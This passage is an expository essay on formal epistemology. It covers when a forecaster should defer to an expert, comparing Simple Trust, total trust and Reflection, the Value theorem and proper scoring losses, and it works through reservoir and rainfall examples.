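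A case of Dorst's shows why "at least" succeeds where "exactly" fails. You think that you and a colleague, Imani, are equally likely to be the expert, while Imani is certain that she is. If you learn that the expert is exactly 50% confident that Imani is the expert, your probability for Imani drops to 0, because only you have that opinion and so you must be the expert. The expert's probability of 0.5 is evidence against Imani because the only other possible value was higher.

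Learning that the expert is *at least* 50% confident of Imani has no such effect. It rules nobody out, so your probability stays at 0.5 and meets the bound. Learning that the expert is at least 60% confident rules you out and raises your probability for Imani to 1, which also meets the bound. A modest expert who learned that her probability was at least t might revise it, but if her opinions are correlated with the truth, she should revise it upwards.

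Levinstein and Spencer (2024), in *Bigger, Badder Bugs*, draw the same contrast for objective chance. In their example, two possible worlds each have probability 0.5, and in each world the chance that it is the actual one is 0.9. Given that the chance of the first world is exactly 0.9, one should be certain of that world, so Reflection fails. Simple Trust holds because certainty is more than 0.9.

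The anti-expert fails Simple Trust. Given that the expert is at least 80% confident that Ana is the expert, the expert must be Ben, so the manager's conditional probability for Ana is 0.

Dorst strengthened the principle so that it also covers what the expert thinks on the supposition of some further event B:

p(A | B and P(A | B) ≥ t) ≥ t.

He proved that anyone willing to let the expert make every decision must satisfy this conditional version. He also proved the converse for experts who would all start from the same probabilities and differ only in their evidence, and he conjectured that the converse held in general. Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, who helped write *Deference Done Better*, refuted the conjecture with a counterexample they found by computer.

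### A contract that every candidate would accept

The counterexample needs three possibilities, so suppose the coming year will be wet, ordinary or dry. A third climatologist, Carla, has joined the authority, and each of the three has studied one kind of year. Ana is the expert if the year will be wet, Ben if it will be ordinary, and Carla if it will be dry. A contractor offers the manager a deal that would earn the reservoir £29,000 in a wet year, lose £3,000 in an ordinary one and lose £13,000 in a dry one. X is the profit from the deal in thousands of pounds.

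| | Wet | Ordinary | Dry | Expectation of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit X | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Ana's probabilities | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Ben's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Carla's probabilities | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Manager's probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |

The manager satisfies Simple Trust. The expert gives a wet year a probability of at least 0.45 only if Ana is the expert, and then the year is certainly wet. The expert gives it at least 0.30 if Ana or Carla is the expert, and the manager's probability for a wet year is then 0.17/(0.17 + 0.27), or about 0.39. The expert gives it at least 0.15 in every case, and the manager's own probability is 0.17. The condition also holds for the other events and for the conditional probabilities.

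Yet the manager should not let the expert decide about the contract, even though she trusts the expert's probability for every event. Ana, Ben and Carla each expect the contract to make money, so the expert will certainly accept it. The manager expects it to lose £260, and she would get zero by declining.

Simple Trust doesn't cover the contract because the contract's payoff takes three different values. Each event splits the possibilities into two groups, and the manager and the expert satisfy Simple Trust on every such split. The contract's expected payoff depends on all three possibilities at once, and the manager disagrees with all three candidates about it.

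### Total trust

The remedy is to apply the same condition to quantities. With R for the expert's estimate of X, total trust on X requires that, for every threshold t,

E[X | R ≥ t] ≥ t and E[X | R ≤ t] ≤ t.

Total trust without qualification requires this for every quantity X. Simple Trust is total trust restricted to quantities that are 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the contract case, R is certain to be at least 0.3, but the manager's expectation of X given that fact is still −0.26, so she does not totally trust the expert.

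Total trust also covers comparisons. Conditional on the expert's expectation of one quantity being at least as high as their expectation of another, the forecaster's expectation of the first should be at least as high as their expectation of the second. This follows from applying the condition to the difference between the two quantities, with a threshold of zero.

Dorst and colleagues use a picture to explain why this is the right amount of strengthening. With three possibilities, every set of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. A threshold on some quantity is a straight line across the triangle. A forecaster trusts the expert across a line if, after learning which side the expert is on, the forecaster ends up on that side too. Simple Trust covers only the lines parallel to an edge, and its conditional version adds the lines through a corner. In the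 contract case, the line where the expected profit is zero separates the three climatologists from the manager. That line is neither parallel to an edge nor through a corner, so neither version of Simple Trust covers it, but total trust does because it covers every straight line.

The reason for stopping at straight lines is that somebody who defers to an expert without knowing the expert's opinion may hold an average of the possible ones. That person can therefore be required to share a feature of the expert's opinions only if averaging preserves it. Suppose an expert already knows whether the year will be wet, so that her probability for it is either 0 or 1. The manager hasn't been told which it is, so he can defer to her completely and still have a probability of 0.5. It would be wrong to require him to share the feature "has a probability of 0 or 1", because averaging doesn't preserve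 it.

A feature survives averaging if, whenever several opinions have it, their average has it too. "At least t" survives averaging, and so does its absence, "below t". "Exactly t" also survives, but its absence does not, since an opinion above t and one below t can average to t. Both sides of a division survive averaging only when the division is a straight line. Reflection amounts to the demand that one share every feature of the expert's opinion that survives averaging. Total trust demands this only for features whose absence also survives, and modest experts can meet that demand.

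### Value

Dorst and colleagues test all these principles against Value, the preference for having the expert make any decision on one's behalf. The expert applies her own probabilities to the forecaster's payoffs, so the test concerns only the quality of her opinions and not whether she shares the forecaster's interests. Take any finite menu of options, and let S be the payoff from taking whichever option the expert thinks best. Value requires that

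E[S] ≥ E[O] for every option O on the menu,

where the expectations are the forecaster's. If the expert rates several options equally, this must hold however she breaks the tie.

Their main theorem about decisions is that a forecaster totally trusts an expert on every quantity if and only if she satisfies Value. Both halves of the proof are short when there are no ties.

Suppose first that total trust fails, so that for some X and t the manager's expectation of X given R ≥ t is a, which is below t. (If an upper bound fails instead, the same argument works with −X.) She faces a choice between X and a fixed payment s, where s is below t but above both a and every possible value of R less than t. If she defers, the expert will take X exactly when R ≥ t. In those cases she expects X to pay a, which is less than s, and in all other cases she receives s. She would therefore do better by taking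 s for certain, so Value fails. The contract is an example with a fixed payment of zero.

For the other half, suppose that total trust holds but the manager expects more from some option O than from letting the expert choose, so her expectation of O − S is positive. At least one candidate expert must also have a positive expectation of O − S. Otherwise R for that quantity would certainly be at most zero, and by total trust her expectation would be too.

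Let M be the largest expectation that any candidate has of any option's payoff minus S, and let B be an option for which some candidate's expectation is M. M is positive. Any candidate whose expectation of B − S is M must choose B, because if she preferred another option C, her expectation of C − S would be larger than M. Wherever the expert chooses B, S is the payoff of B, so B − S is zero. The manager's expectation of B − S, conditional on the expert's being at least M, is therefore zero. This is less than M, which contradicts total trust.

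Ties between options need more work, and the paper's appendix supplies what it calls an "excruciating" argument for them.

Value can also be defended with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the manager in the contract case plans to adopt the expert's opinions in January, whatever they turn out to be. In December, somebody offers her the reverse of the contract for a fee of £100. She would lose £29,100 in a wet year, gain £2,900 in an ordinary one and gain £12,900 in a dry one. She expects to gain £160, so she accepts. In January she is offered the contract itself, and she accepts that too, whichever of the three climatologists' opinions she has adopted. The two deals cancel, so she loses the £100 fee whatever the weather. Dorst and colleagues prove that, provided each bet has fixed terms, such a set of bets exists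 exactly when Value fails.

Value also has a counterpart in accuracy. Molinari (2023) later proved this directly for all quantities at once, in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*.

### Which experts one can totally trust

The definition of total trust refers to infinitely many quantities, so it is no use as a checklist. Dorst and colleagues give a finite test. A forecaster totally trusts an expert on everything if and only if:

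- her own probabilities are a weighted average of those of the candidates she thinks might be the expert;
- every one of those candidates is "modestly informed".

A candidate is modestly informed if her opinions are a weighted average of two sets of opinions: those she would have if she learned that she was the expert, and the actual opinions of the other people she thinks might be the expert.

Two sets of opinions from the paper, applied here to the three climatologists, show how small the difference can be. As before, Ana is the expert in wet years, Ben in ordinary ones and Carla in dry ones.

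| Probabilities of wet, ordinary, dry | First set (F1) | Second set (F2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Ben | 5/16, 8/16, 3/16 | 6/16, 8/16, 2/16 |
| Carla | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

If Ben learned that he was the expert, he would be certain of an ordinary year. In F1, his actual opinions are a weighted average of that certainty (with weight 1/3), Ana's opinions (7/12) and Carla's opinions (1/12). Ana and Carla pass the same test, so a manager who thinks the three kinds of year equally likely can totally trust the expert.

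In F2, Ben has moved a probability of one sixteenth from dry to wet. Reproducing his opinions would now require giving Carla's a weight of minus one sixth, and an average can't have negative weights. Suppose a contract pays 5 in a wet year, −1 in an ordinary one and −10 in a dry one. Its expected payoff is −0.25 for Ana, 0.125 for Ben and −4 for Carla. The expert therefore accepts it only if Ben is the expert, and in that case the year is ordinary and the contract loses 1. The manager could not totally trust this expert, whatever her own probabilities were.

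Neither half of the test implies the other. Ana and Ben, the humble pair who each back the other, are not modestly informed, although the manager's 50% is an average of their opinions. All three climatologists in the £29,000 contract case are modestly informed, but no average of their opinions gives the manager's probabilities, because their expectations are all positive and the manager's is negative.

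Dorst and colleagues offer an interpretation in terms of hunches. Several people reason about a problem, each arrives at a hunch, and they then discover that they disagree. A person's hunch is the opinion she would hold if she were sure she had reasoned well. A modestly informed person ends up somewhere between her own hunch and the considered opinions of the others. Reflection allows her only to stick to her hunch without any doubt or to give it no weight beyond what the others' opinions already contain. Total trust also allows everything in between.

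### Objections to Value as the test

Total trust is fragile in practice, since a shift of one sixteenth in one candidate's opinion was enough to destroy it. Yet in F2, a manager who thinks the three years equally likely expects to lose only a third of a unit by letting the expert decide on the exposing contract. The definition doesn't distinguish this case from the anti-expert, because both fail it. Judging *how far* an expert falls short requires a measure of the expected loss, which the principle doesn't provide.

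Timothy Williamson and Nilanjan Das have a more pointed objection, which Dorst and colleagues report. Many experts satisfy Value even though always paying the highest price they would pay leads to an expected loss. In the confident version of the Ana and Ben example, suppose a ticket is worth £1 if Ana is the expert, and the manager promises to buy it at a price equal to the expert's probability that Ana is the expert. If Ana is the expert, the manager pays 90p and gains 10p. If Ben is, the manager pays 20p and loses all of it. Her expected loss is 5p, even though she totally trusts the expert.

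Dorst and colleagues answer that buying at 90p and buying at 20p are different options, and that Value always compares the same options across all the possibilities. They are inclined to think that a loss on a bet with shifting terms doesn't show irrationality, but they say the matter needs more discussion. Their reply seems sufficient for scored forecasts. The loss for a given report and outcome is the same whatever the expert thinks, so the forecaster always chooses from the same options.

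Value also imposes conditions on experts. For example, an expert who is certain of something must be certain that the expert is certain of it. Dorst and colleagues treat such conditions as tests that a theory of evidence or of chance should pass. A critic can reply that if good evidence sometimes breaks the condition, then one may defer to one's evidence without satisfying Value. Neither side can settle this from the theorems alone, because the answer depends on what evidence is.

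Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, gives a small example that limits what one can infer from Value even when it holds. Wet, ordinary and dry years are equally likely, and a contract pays 3, 9 and −6 in them. Two advisers know different amounts:

| Year | What the sharper adviser leaves open | What the duller adviser leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | wet, dry | wet, ordinary, dry |
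| Ordinary | ordinary | ordinary, dry |
| Dry | dry | dry |

The sharper adviser always rules out at least as much as the duller one. She declines the contract in a wet year, when she weighs 3 against −6, and accepts only in an ordinary year, so following her has an expected return of 3. The duller adviser accepts in both wet and ordinary years, for an expected return of 4. Someone with no adviser would accept every time and expect a return of 2.

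Both advisers satisfy Value, since following either is at least as good as deciding alone, whatever the options. But the less informed adviser does better here. In a wet year, the better-informed adviser leaves open that the year is dry, although she could have ruled this out because she would have known if it were dry. So even if a forecaster totally trusts two experts and knows which has more information, that is not enough to decide which to follow.

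Other work since 2021 considers people who cannot give a single probability and say only that a wet year is, for instance, between 20% and 40% likely. The statistician I. J. Good had shown that people with precise probabilities should expect free evidence to improve their decisions, or at least not to harm them. His theorem fails for imprecise probabilities, and *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) proposes two deference principles in response. A later draft, *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* (Molinari, 2024), assumes that one defers to people whose opinions would lead to better decisions, and derives principles of the Reflection type from that assumption. The idea behind Value therefore has some use outside the setting of Dorst and colleagues' theorem, although it supports a different principle for imprecise probabilities.

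### Infinitely many possibilities

The theorem about Value assumes finitely many possibilities and a finite menu, and Weatherson shows that it fails in both directions without such limits.

In one of his cases, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes x flips, the expert learns only that it took at least x. For each whole number i, there is an option that pays a prize if the coin takes more than i flips to land tails, and nothing otherwise. The prize is larger for larger i. Option x is one of the options the expert rates best, but it pays nothing. An expert who always picks option x therefore never wins anything, although each option has a positive expected payoff. The novice totally trusts this expert but does not satisfy Value.

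The example relies on unbounded prizes, which Weatherson grants are known to produce paradoxes. It also needs an unlimited menu of options, so it drops other assumptions of the theorem besides the limit on possibilities. And it depends on how the expert breaks ties, since other options she rates just as highly would have paid something.

In his second case, payoffs are bounded, and Value holds but total trust fails. The expert learns instead that the number of flips is at most its actual value. If the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero, she learns nothing. Consider a quantity that is 1 − 1/2ⁿ if tails first comes up on flip n, and 0 if it never does. The expert's estimate of it approaches two thirds as n grows but reaches two thirds only if tails never comes up. Given that her estimate is at least two thirds, the quantity is therefore 0, which violates total trust.

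This case is weaker than it looks, because the failure occurs only in an event of probability zero. Dorst and colleagues apply their principles only where the conditional probability is well defined. The usual definition divides by the probability of the condition, so the conditional probability is undefined here.

Weatherson argues that infinite models can matter even for people, who can think about only finitely many things, because all such models are idealisations and an infinite one is sometimes the better fit. It would be silly to model someone who is thinking of a circle as thinking of a polygon with very many sides. A scientist who treats rainfall as normally distributed is also using an infinite model, and doing so is sensible. He concedes that models with unbounded or discontinuous payoffs are less useful. But the rain gauge reads to the nearest millimetre and has a maximum reading,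 so the finite theorem applies to what the authority will measure.

### Trust on one quantity

To forecast the rain, the manager needs total trust only on X, the reading at her gauge. Trust on a single quantity requires both the lower and the upper bound in the definition. When the condition covers all quantities, the lower bound implies the upper one because it also applies to −X, but trust on X alone does not cover −X. Suppose R is equally likely to be 40 or 60, and the manager would expect 55 cm of rain given that R is 40 and 70 cm given that R is 60. She satisfies every lower bound. But given that R is at most 40, she expects 55, which violates the upper bound, so she does not totally trust the expert on X.

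Limiting trust to one quantity also removes the link between Reflection and modesty. If the forecaster is sure that the expert has no self-doubt, total trust on everything is equivalent to Reflection, but trust on rainfall alone is still weaker, as with the manager who expects 65 after seeing a 62. And the proof that ruled out Reflection for modest experts no longer applies, because it used the event that a particular person is the expert, which is not a fact about rain.

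A forecaster satisfies Value on a question, such as what kind of year it will be, if she would let the expert make any decision whose payoffs depend only on the answer. By the proof given above, Value on a question implies total trust on every quantity X that the answer determines, because the payoffs of choosing between X and a fixed payment depend only on the answer. Dorst and colleagues conjectured that the converse also holds but had no proof.

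The proof for trust on everything does not work when the manager trusts the expert only about the weather. It applied total trust to B − S, but S depends on which option the expert chooses, and so on the expert's opinions as well as the weather. Trust about the weather alone does not cover such a quantity. This problem does not arise when a decision's payoffs rise or fall in proportion to a single quantity, because the decision can then be broken into thresholds on that quantity, just as the losses for the mean can. A choice among several contracts that pay differently in wet, ordinary and dry years cannot generally be broken up this way.

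## When delegating to the expert is expected to score as well

The choice of what to report about one quantity splits into thresholds in this way, so the manager needs to trust the climatologist only about her gauge. Dorst and colleagues prove that she totally trusts him on X if and only if, under every loss that is strictly proper for the mean, she expects his estimate R to have no higher a loss than her own estimate m. If she does totally trust him, delegating is strictly better under every such loss, unless she is certain that R will equal m.

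The theorem compares delegating with reporting m, and does not cover what she should report once she has seen R.

### One threshold at a time

Every loss in the family is a weighted sum of threshold losses, so we can compare the two plans at a single threshold t and then add up the results.

Take a t above m. Her own estimate is below t. His is also at or below t unless R exceeds t, and in those cases the two reports have the same threshold loss. Now suppose R exceeds t. If the rain is below t, his report is on the wrong side and costs t − X, while hers costs nothing. If the rain is above t, hers costs X − t and his costs nothing. In both cases, his loss minus hers is t − X. The expected difference at this threshold is therefore

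p(R > t) × (t − E[X | R > t]).

Delegating is no worse here if E[X | R > t] is at least t, which is what total trust requires.

For a t below m, the plans differ only when R is at or below t, and the same reasoning gives

p(R ≤ t) × (E[X | R ≤ t] − t).

Delegating is no worse here if E[X | R ≤ t] is at most t, which total trust also requires. Adding over thresholds gives the whole difference between the two plans:

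E[L(R, X)] − E[L(m, X)] = ∫ₜ≥ₘ p(R > t)(t − E[X | R > t]) λ(dt) + ∫ₜ<ₘ p(R ≤ t)(E[X | R ≤ t] − t) λ(dt).

If she totally trusts him, nothing under either integral is positive, so delegating is at least as good whatever the weights λ.

In the rain example, the climatologist is equally likely to publish 45 or 62. The forecaster's own estimate is 54, and she would expect 43 after a 45 and 65 after a 62. Delegating and reporting 54 differ only at thresholds between 45 and 62. At a threshold t between 45 and 54, delegating lowers the expected loss, before weighting, by (t − 43)/2, which rises from 1 to 5.5. Between 54 and 62, it lowers it by (65 − t)/2, which falls from 5.5 to 1.5. Integrated over the thresholds, these reductions total 57.25. Squared error gives every threshold a weight of 2, so delegating lowers the expected loss by 114.5, the difference between the 344 and 229.5 calculated earlier.

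For the converse, suppose total trust fails. The definition also requires lower bounds at thresholds below m and upper bounds above it, but these follow from the other bounds. If t is below m and she expects at most t when R is at most t, she must expect at least m in the remaining cases, or her overall expectation could not be m. So one of the two integrands must be positive at some threshold. Because R has only finitely many possible values, that integrand stays positive over an interval of thresholds. A loss that puts nearly all its weight on that interval and a little everywhere else is strictly proper for the mean, and she expects her own estimate to do better than R under it.

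Catrin Campbell-Moore and Daniel Rothschild helped Dorst and colleagues find another proof that avoids the integral. It uses the fact that under a strictly proper loss, the expected loss rises as a report moves away from the mean. Suppose the climatologist's possible figures above 54 are 57, 62 and 70. If he publishes 70, she expects at least 70, so reporting 70 beats reporting any lower number. If he publishes 62 or more, she expects at least 62, so reporting 62 in all those cases beats reporting any lower number, and switching to 70 when he publishes 70 lowers her expected loss further. Repeating the step for 57 shows that reporting his figure beats reporting 54 across all the cases where his figure is higher. The same argument in reverse covers the figures below 54.

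### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves out

Dorst and colleagues assume finitely many possibilities and a loss that is absolutely continuous in the report. The expert's probabilities must also be coherent, which keeps R between the lowest and highest possible values of X. The proof uses nothing else about where R comes from, so R could be the output of a computer model, provided it stays in that range.

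All the expectations are the manager's. If she has far too high an opinion of a bad climatologist, she can totally trust him and expect to gain by delegating, but she will probably score worse than she expects.

Because the theorem concerns one quantity at a time, it also covers an expert who has no self-doubt but whom the manager doesn't trust enough to satisfy Reflection. In an example adapted from the paper, X is 1 if the reservoir's spillway overflows and 0 if it doesn't. The expert will publish 1, 0.6 or 0, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The manager thinks a 1 or a 0 would be correct, but after a 0.6 she would give an overflow a probability of 0.5.

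When the expert publishes 0.6, her own 0.5 would be the better report. Yet she totally trusts the expert on X, since her expectation is 2/3 given a figure of at least 0.6 and 1/3 given a figure of at most 0.6. By the theorem, delegating therefore has a lower expected loss than reporting 0.5 under every strictly proper loss. Under squared error, the expected loss is 0.13 for delegating and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. Delegating has an expected loss 0.01 higher when the expert publishes 0.6, but its advantage at the other two figures is much larger.

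However, total trust does constrain the most extreme figures. When t is the highest figure the expert could publish, the manager must expect at least that much if he publishes it. If he publishes his lowest possible figure, she must expect no more than that. A climatologist whose figures are each 1 cm too low on average therefore fails the condition, because she expects 1 cm more than his lowest figure when he publishes it. The error is easy to correct, but delegating means reporting his figure uncorrected.

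### All quantities at once

Dorst and colleagues extend their result to an expert's whole set of estimates by adding the losses on separate quantities. Molinari gives a direct proof using the philosopher Jason Konek's method of scoring all the estimates together.

Konek's score treats quantities as gambles. A person finds a gamble acceptable if they expect it to pay at least zero. Once the facts are in, they may turn out to have accepted a gamble that loses money or declined one that would have paid. The score adds up the money lost or forgone over all possible gambles, with a weight on each region of gambles. Konek shows that the score is strictly proper if three conditions hold:

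- the weighting is spread out, so that no set of gambles with zero volume has any weight;
- every open region of gambles has some weight;
- each region has the same weight as its mirror image, in which all gains and losses change sign.

The threshold argument then applies with almost no changes. Delegating affects the score on a gamble only when the forecaster and the expert disagree about accepting it, and the expected improvement in score depends on what the forecaster expects the gamble to pay in those cases. For the rain gauge, accepting the gamble that pays X − t is the same as estimating at least t. Molinari concludes that a forecaster totally trusts an expert on everything if and only if, under every score of this kind, she expects the expert to be at least as accurate as herself.

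The converse needs an extra step because individual gambles have no weight, so a failure of trust on a single gamble would not change the score. But if trust fails on one gamble, it also fails on all the gambles that pay slightly more in every case, and these fill an open region. A score can put enough weight on that region and its mirror image that the forecaster expects their own estimates to score better than the expert's.

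### Squared error alone

A manager whose authority has announced that it will use squared error doesn't need a guarantee that covers every proper loss. She can compare the two expected losses directly. Her own estimate has an expected loss equal to the variance of X. For delegating, split the error R − X into its mean, E[R] − m, and its variation around that mean:

E[(R − X)²] = Var(R − X) + (E[R] − m)² = Var(R) + Var(X) − 2Cov(R, X) + (E[R] − m)².

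Cov(R, X) is the covariance, the average product of R's and X's distances from their means. It is positive when high figures from the expert tend to go with high rainfall. Subtracting Var(X) shows that delegating is no worse exactly when

2Cov(R, X) ≥ Var(R) + (E[R] − m)².

So the covariance must be large enough to offset both the variation in the expert's figures and any overall bias. For the climatologist who publishes 45 or 62, the left side is 187 and the right side is 72.5, a difference of 114.5, as before.

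This condition is much weaker than total trust. Total trust fails for the climatologist whose figures, whatever their value, are 1 cm too low on average, and it fails however much those figures vary. But the covariance equals Var(R), so delegating to him is expected to score at least as well under squared error as not delegating, as long as the standard deviation of his figures is at least 1 cm.

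The contractor's deal from the discussion of Simple Trust shows how lopsided the comparison can be. In thousands of pounds, her estimate of the profit is −0.26, and the expert's is 6.9 in a wet year, 0.3 in an ordinary one and 0.6 in a dry one. If the authority grades these estimates by squared error, her own has an expected loss of about 194, against about 139 for the expert's. The two estimates differ over three ranges of thresholds:

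| Threshold t | When the expert's estimate exceeds t | Her expectation of X in those cases | Change in squared error from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.26 to 0.3 | always | −0.26 | +0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | wet or dry years | 3.23 | −0.7 |
| 0.6 to 6.9 | wet years | 29 | −54.1 |

Trust fails only in the top row, at thresholds close to zero. The failure barely affects squared error because the expert does so much better on wet years.

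To show the failure, Dorst and colleagues construct a loss that is strictly proper for the mean, with a weight of 1 on thresholds between −0.1 and 0.1 and a weight of 0.001 on all others. Under this loss, the expert's estimate has an expected loss of about 1.11, and the manager's has about 1.08. Nobody would choose this loss to grade forecasts in general, but it is close to the right one for somebody who will use the estimate only to decide whether to sign the contract, since that decision depends on whether the profit is above or below zero. Even if the extra weight covered the whole range where the manager does better, the weight there would have to be about 175 times the weight elsewhere before her own estimate had the lower expected loss.

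### An expert whose figures follow a bell curve

Many forecasters would describe an expert by how much they would change their own forecast when the expert's figure changes. Suppose the manager thinks that the expert's figure R follows a bell curve with mean m, and that for each unit R differs from m, she should expect X to differ from m by β units in the same direction. If β is 1, she would adopt the expert's figure. If β is less than 1, she thinks the expert overreacts and would move only part of the way from m to R.

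The covariance of R and X is then β Var(R), and there is no overall bias, so the squared-error condition becomes 2β Var(R) ≥ Var(R). Delegating has the lower expected squared error when β is above 0.5, and the two plans tie when β is 0.5.

Total trust is a stricter condition. Here we measure everything from m and take R to have a standard deviation of 1. Given that R exceeds a threshold t above zero, she expects X to be β times the average of R over those cases, and total trust requires this product to be at least t.

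| Threshold t | Average of R when R exceeds t | Lowest β that satisfies trust at t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 0.91 |

The average of R given that R exceeds t is always above t, but the gap shrinks as t moves into the tail. The β required therefore rises towards 1, and no β below 1 is enough for every threshold. With β = 0.8, her expectation of X is 1.22 given that R exceeds 1, so trust holds, but it is 1.90 given that R exceeds 2, so trust fails.

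Trust fails at thresholds more than about 1.66 standard deviations above the mean and, by symmetry, at those equally far below it. The expert's figure is that extreme in about one year in ten. Under squared error, delegating adds about 0.009 in total to the manager's loss at these thresholds and removes about 0.609 at the others. Only a loss with most of its weight on extreme thresholds would favour her own estimate. A dam engineer who cares only about record floods might well use such a loss.

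The theorem as stated doesn't cover a bell curve, which has infinitely many possible values, but the threshold formula still applies because it needs only finite expectations. The failure doesn't depend on infinite tails. If the authority capped the climatologist's figures, a manager with a β below 1 would still expect less than the highest figure she thought he might publish.

A common reason for β to be below 1 is unrelated error in the published figure. Suppose the climatologist's original figure is exactly right on average, but a clerk adds an unrelated error before publication. If both the original figure and the error follow bell curves, β is the variance of the original figure divided by the variance of the published one. An error with a quarter of the original figure's variance gives β = 0.8. Under squared error, delegating is expected to score better until the error's variance reaches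 that of the original figure, but even the slightest error of this kind violates total trust.

### One loss or every proper loss

Whether total trust is the right standard therefore depends on which losses matter. Philosophers who want to measure the accuracy of a person's beliefs for its own sake, rather than to grade the person, disagree about how many ways of measuring it are legitimate.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, divides the field into subjectivists, who think the choice of a loss expresses a person's own values, and objectivists, who think one loss is correct for everybody. He says objectivism is perhaps the more popular view, and that objectivists usually take the Brier score to be the correct loss. He counts Richard Pettigrew's 2016 book among the defences of objectivism. Dorst and colleagues cite both Pettigrew and a 2009 paper by James Joyce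 for the claim that squared error is uniquely reasonable. However, Levinstein reads Joyce's paper as leaning towards subjectivism, so it is unclear how firmly Joyce supports that claim.

One argument for objectivism concerns inconsistent beliefs. De Finetti showed that some consistent set of probabilities always beats an inconsistent one under squared error. But which set does so can depend on the loss. If several losses are legitimate, there may be no single set that beats the inconsistent beliefs under all of them, so a critic of those beliefs cannot point to a plainly better set. Aaron Bronfman and Pettigrew conclude that the argument for consistency needs one particular loss. Levinstein doubts that their objection succeeds, and adds that even if it does, it only requires a smaller class of losses, not necessarily a single loss.

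Dorst and colleagues reply in effect that squared error is too coarse to define deference. They give an example in which the forecaster expects the expert to have a lower squared error on every quantity but shouldn't defer. In the weather case, the manager is 80% confident of a wet year and gives ordinary and dry years 10% each. If the year will be ordinary or dry, the expert is certain of the truth. If it will be wet, the expert gives that only 60% and splits the rest evenly between ordinary and dry.

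The expert is therefore always at least 40% confident that the year won't be wet, while the manager is at 20%. Offered a ticket for 30p that pays £1 unless the year is wet, the expert would certainly buy it, and the manager expects to lose 10p if she lets that happen. But her expected squared error for the probability that the year won't be wet is 0.16, against 0.128 for the expert's. Simple Trust fails even though squared error favours the expert on every quantity. (Squared error on all quantities may still imply New Reflection, since they found no counterexample, but New Reflection also permits deference to anti-experts.)

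They describe three ways to justify considering every proper loss:

- people may choose whichever proper loss they like, and deference has to survive any choice;
- one loss is correct, but reasonable people can be unsure which, and deference has to survive that uncertainty;
- it is indeterminate which loss is correct, so an expert is definitely more accurate only if every proper loss agrees.

They don't choose between these views, but they think their theorem lends some support to pluralism. People naturally say they let an expert decide because the expert is more accurate, and that explanation works in general only if "more accurate" means more accurate under every proper loss. Still, this is a weak argument against a committed objectivist, who can accept the theorem and give up the explanation. On that view, accuracy is different from usefulness for decisions, and an expert can be more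 accurate without being useful enough for every bet.

Levinstein proposes choosing a loss based on the decisions a person expects to face. For a probability, the weight on each threshold is the chance of facing a decision that depends on it, multiplied by the expected stakes. Squared error suits someone who is equally likely to face a bet at any price, always with the same stakes. The logarithmic score puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, and the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, puts more on those near one half. No standard rule fits perfectly. For a homeowner estimating the probability of a fire, for example, the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 greatly affects what insurance is worth, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million affects almost nothing.

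In the reservoir case, this account makes the dispute less pressing. The authority has announced the loss it will use to grade the manager, so if she cares only about her grade, she needs only the comparison for that loss. If her forecast will also go to engineers, insurers and farmers whose decisions she cannot foresee, she has a reason to insist on total trust. If she expects delegating to lower the squared error, she can expect it to help them on balance, provided their decisions are spread evenly over the thresholds, but some of them could still end up worse off.

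### Checking every threshold on a track record

If the manager and the climatologist have both forecast the gauge for several years, the manager can use the record to calculate each forecaster's average threshold loss at every threshold t and plot the two averages against t. Ehm and colleagues call this a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who in 1977 drew similar diagrams of what forecasts cost or save their users. One forecaster does at least as well under every loss in the family if and only if that forecaster's curve is never above the other's. With two forecasters, plotting the difference between the curves is often clearer.

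Here is an invented record of four years, in centimetres:

| Year | Her estimate | His estimate | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 46 | 44 |
| 2 | 54 | 50 | 57 |
| 3 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| 4 | 53 | 63 | 80 |

At a threshold of 56, her estimates are on the wrong side in years 2 and 4, by 1 and 24, so her average threshold loss is 25/4 = 6.25. His are on the wrong side in years 2 and 3, by 1 and 4, for an average of 1.25. Five points on the two curves are:

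| Threshold | Her average loss | His average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 51 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 52.5 | 0.13 | 1.25 |
| 56 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 65 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

His average squared error is 101.5, about half of her 202.75. But her curve is lower between 52 and 53 and in a narrow band just above 50, so he doesn't beat her under every proper loss. Average squared error is twice the area under a curve, so the two short stretches where she does better hardly affect it. The diagram is practical because the curves bend or jump only at a report or an outcome, so she needs to check only finitely many points. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) notes that it is easier to verify that one forecast dominates another at every threshold than under every loss in the family.

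Four years is far too short a record, and one wet year accounts for most of the difference. Even with forty years, two forecasters of quite different skill could have curves that cross somewhere by chance. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) therefore uses the threshold losses of Ehm and colleagues to develop statistical tests of whether one forecast outperforms another under every loss that suits the feature being forecast. Such tests can cover the mean, because it is an expectile. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the graphical check to expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk that forecasters have to report together with a quantile.

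### When proper losses disagree

Curves can also cross without sampling error or a mistake by either forecaster. Suppose a pump repair is equally likely to take 1, 5, 20 or 30 hours. Two mechanics, Dana and Eli, can both tell a short repair from a long one. Dana can also tell the two short ones apart, so she forecasts 1, 5 or, for any long repair, 25. Eli can tell the two long ones apart, so he forecasts 20, 30 or, for any short repair, 3. Each reports the correct mean given what they know.

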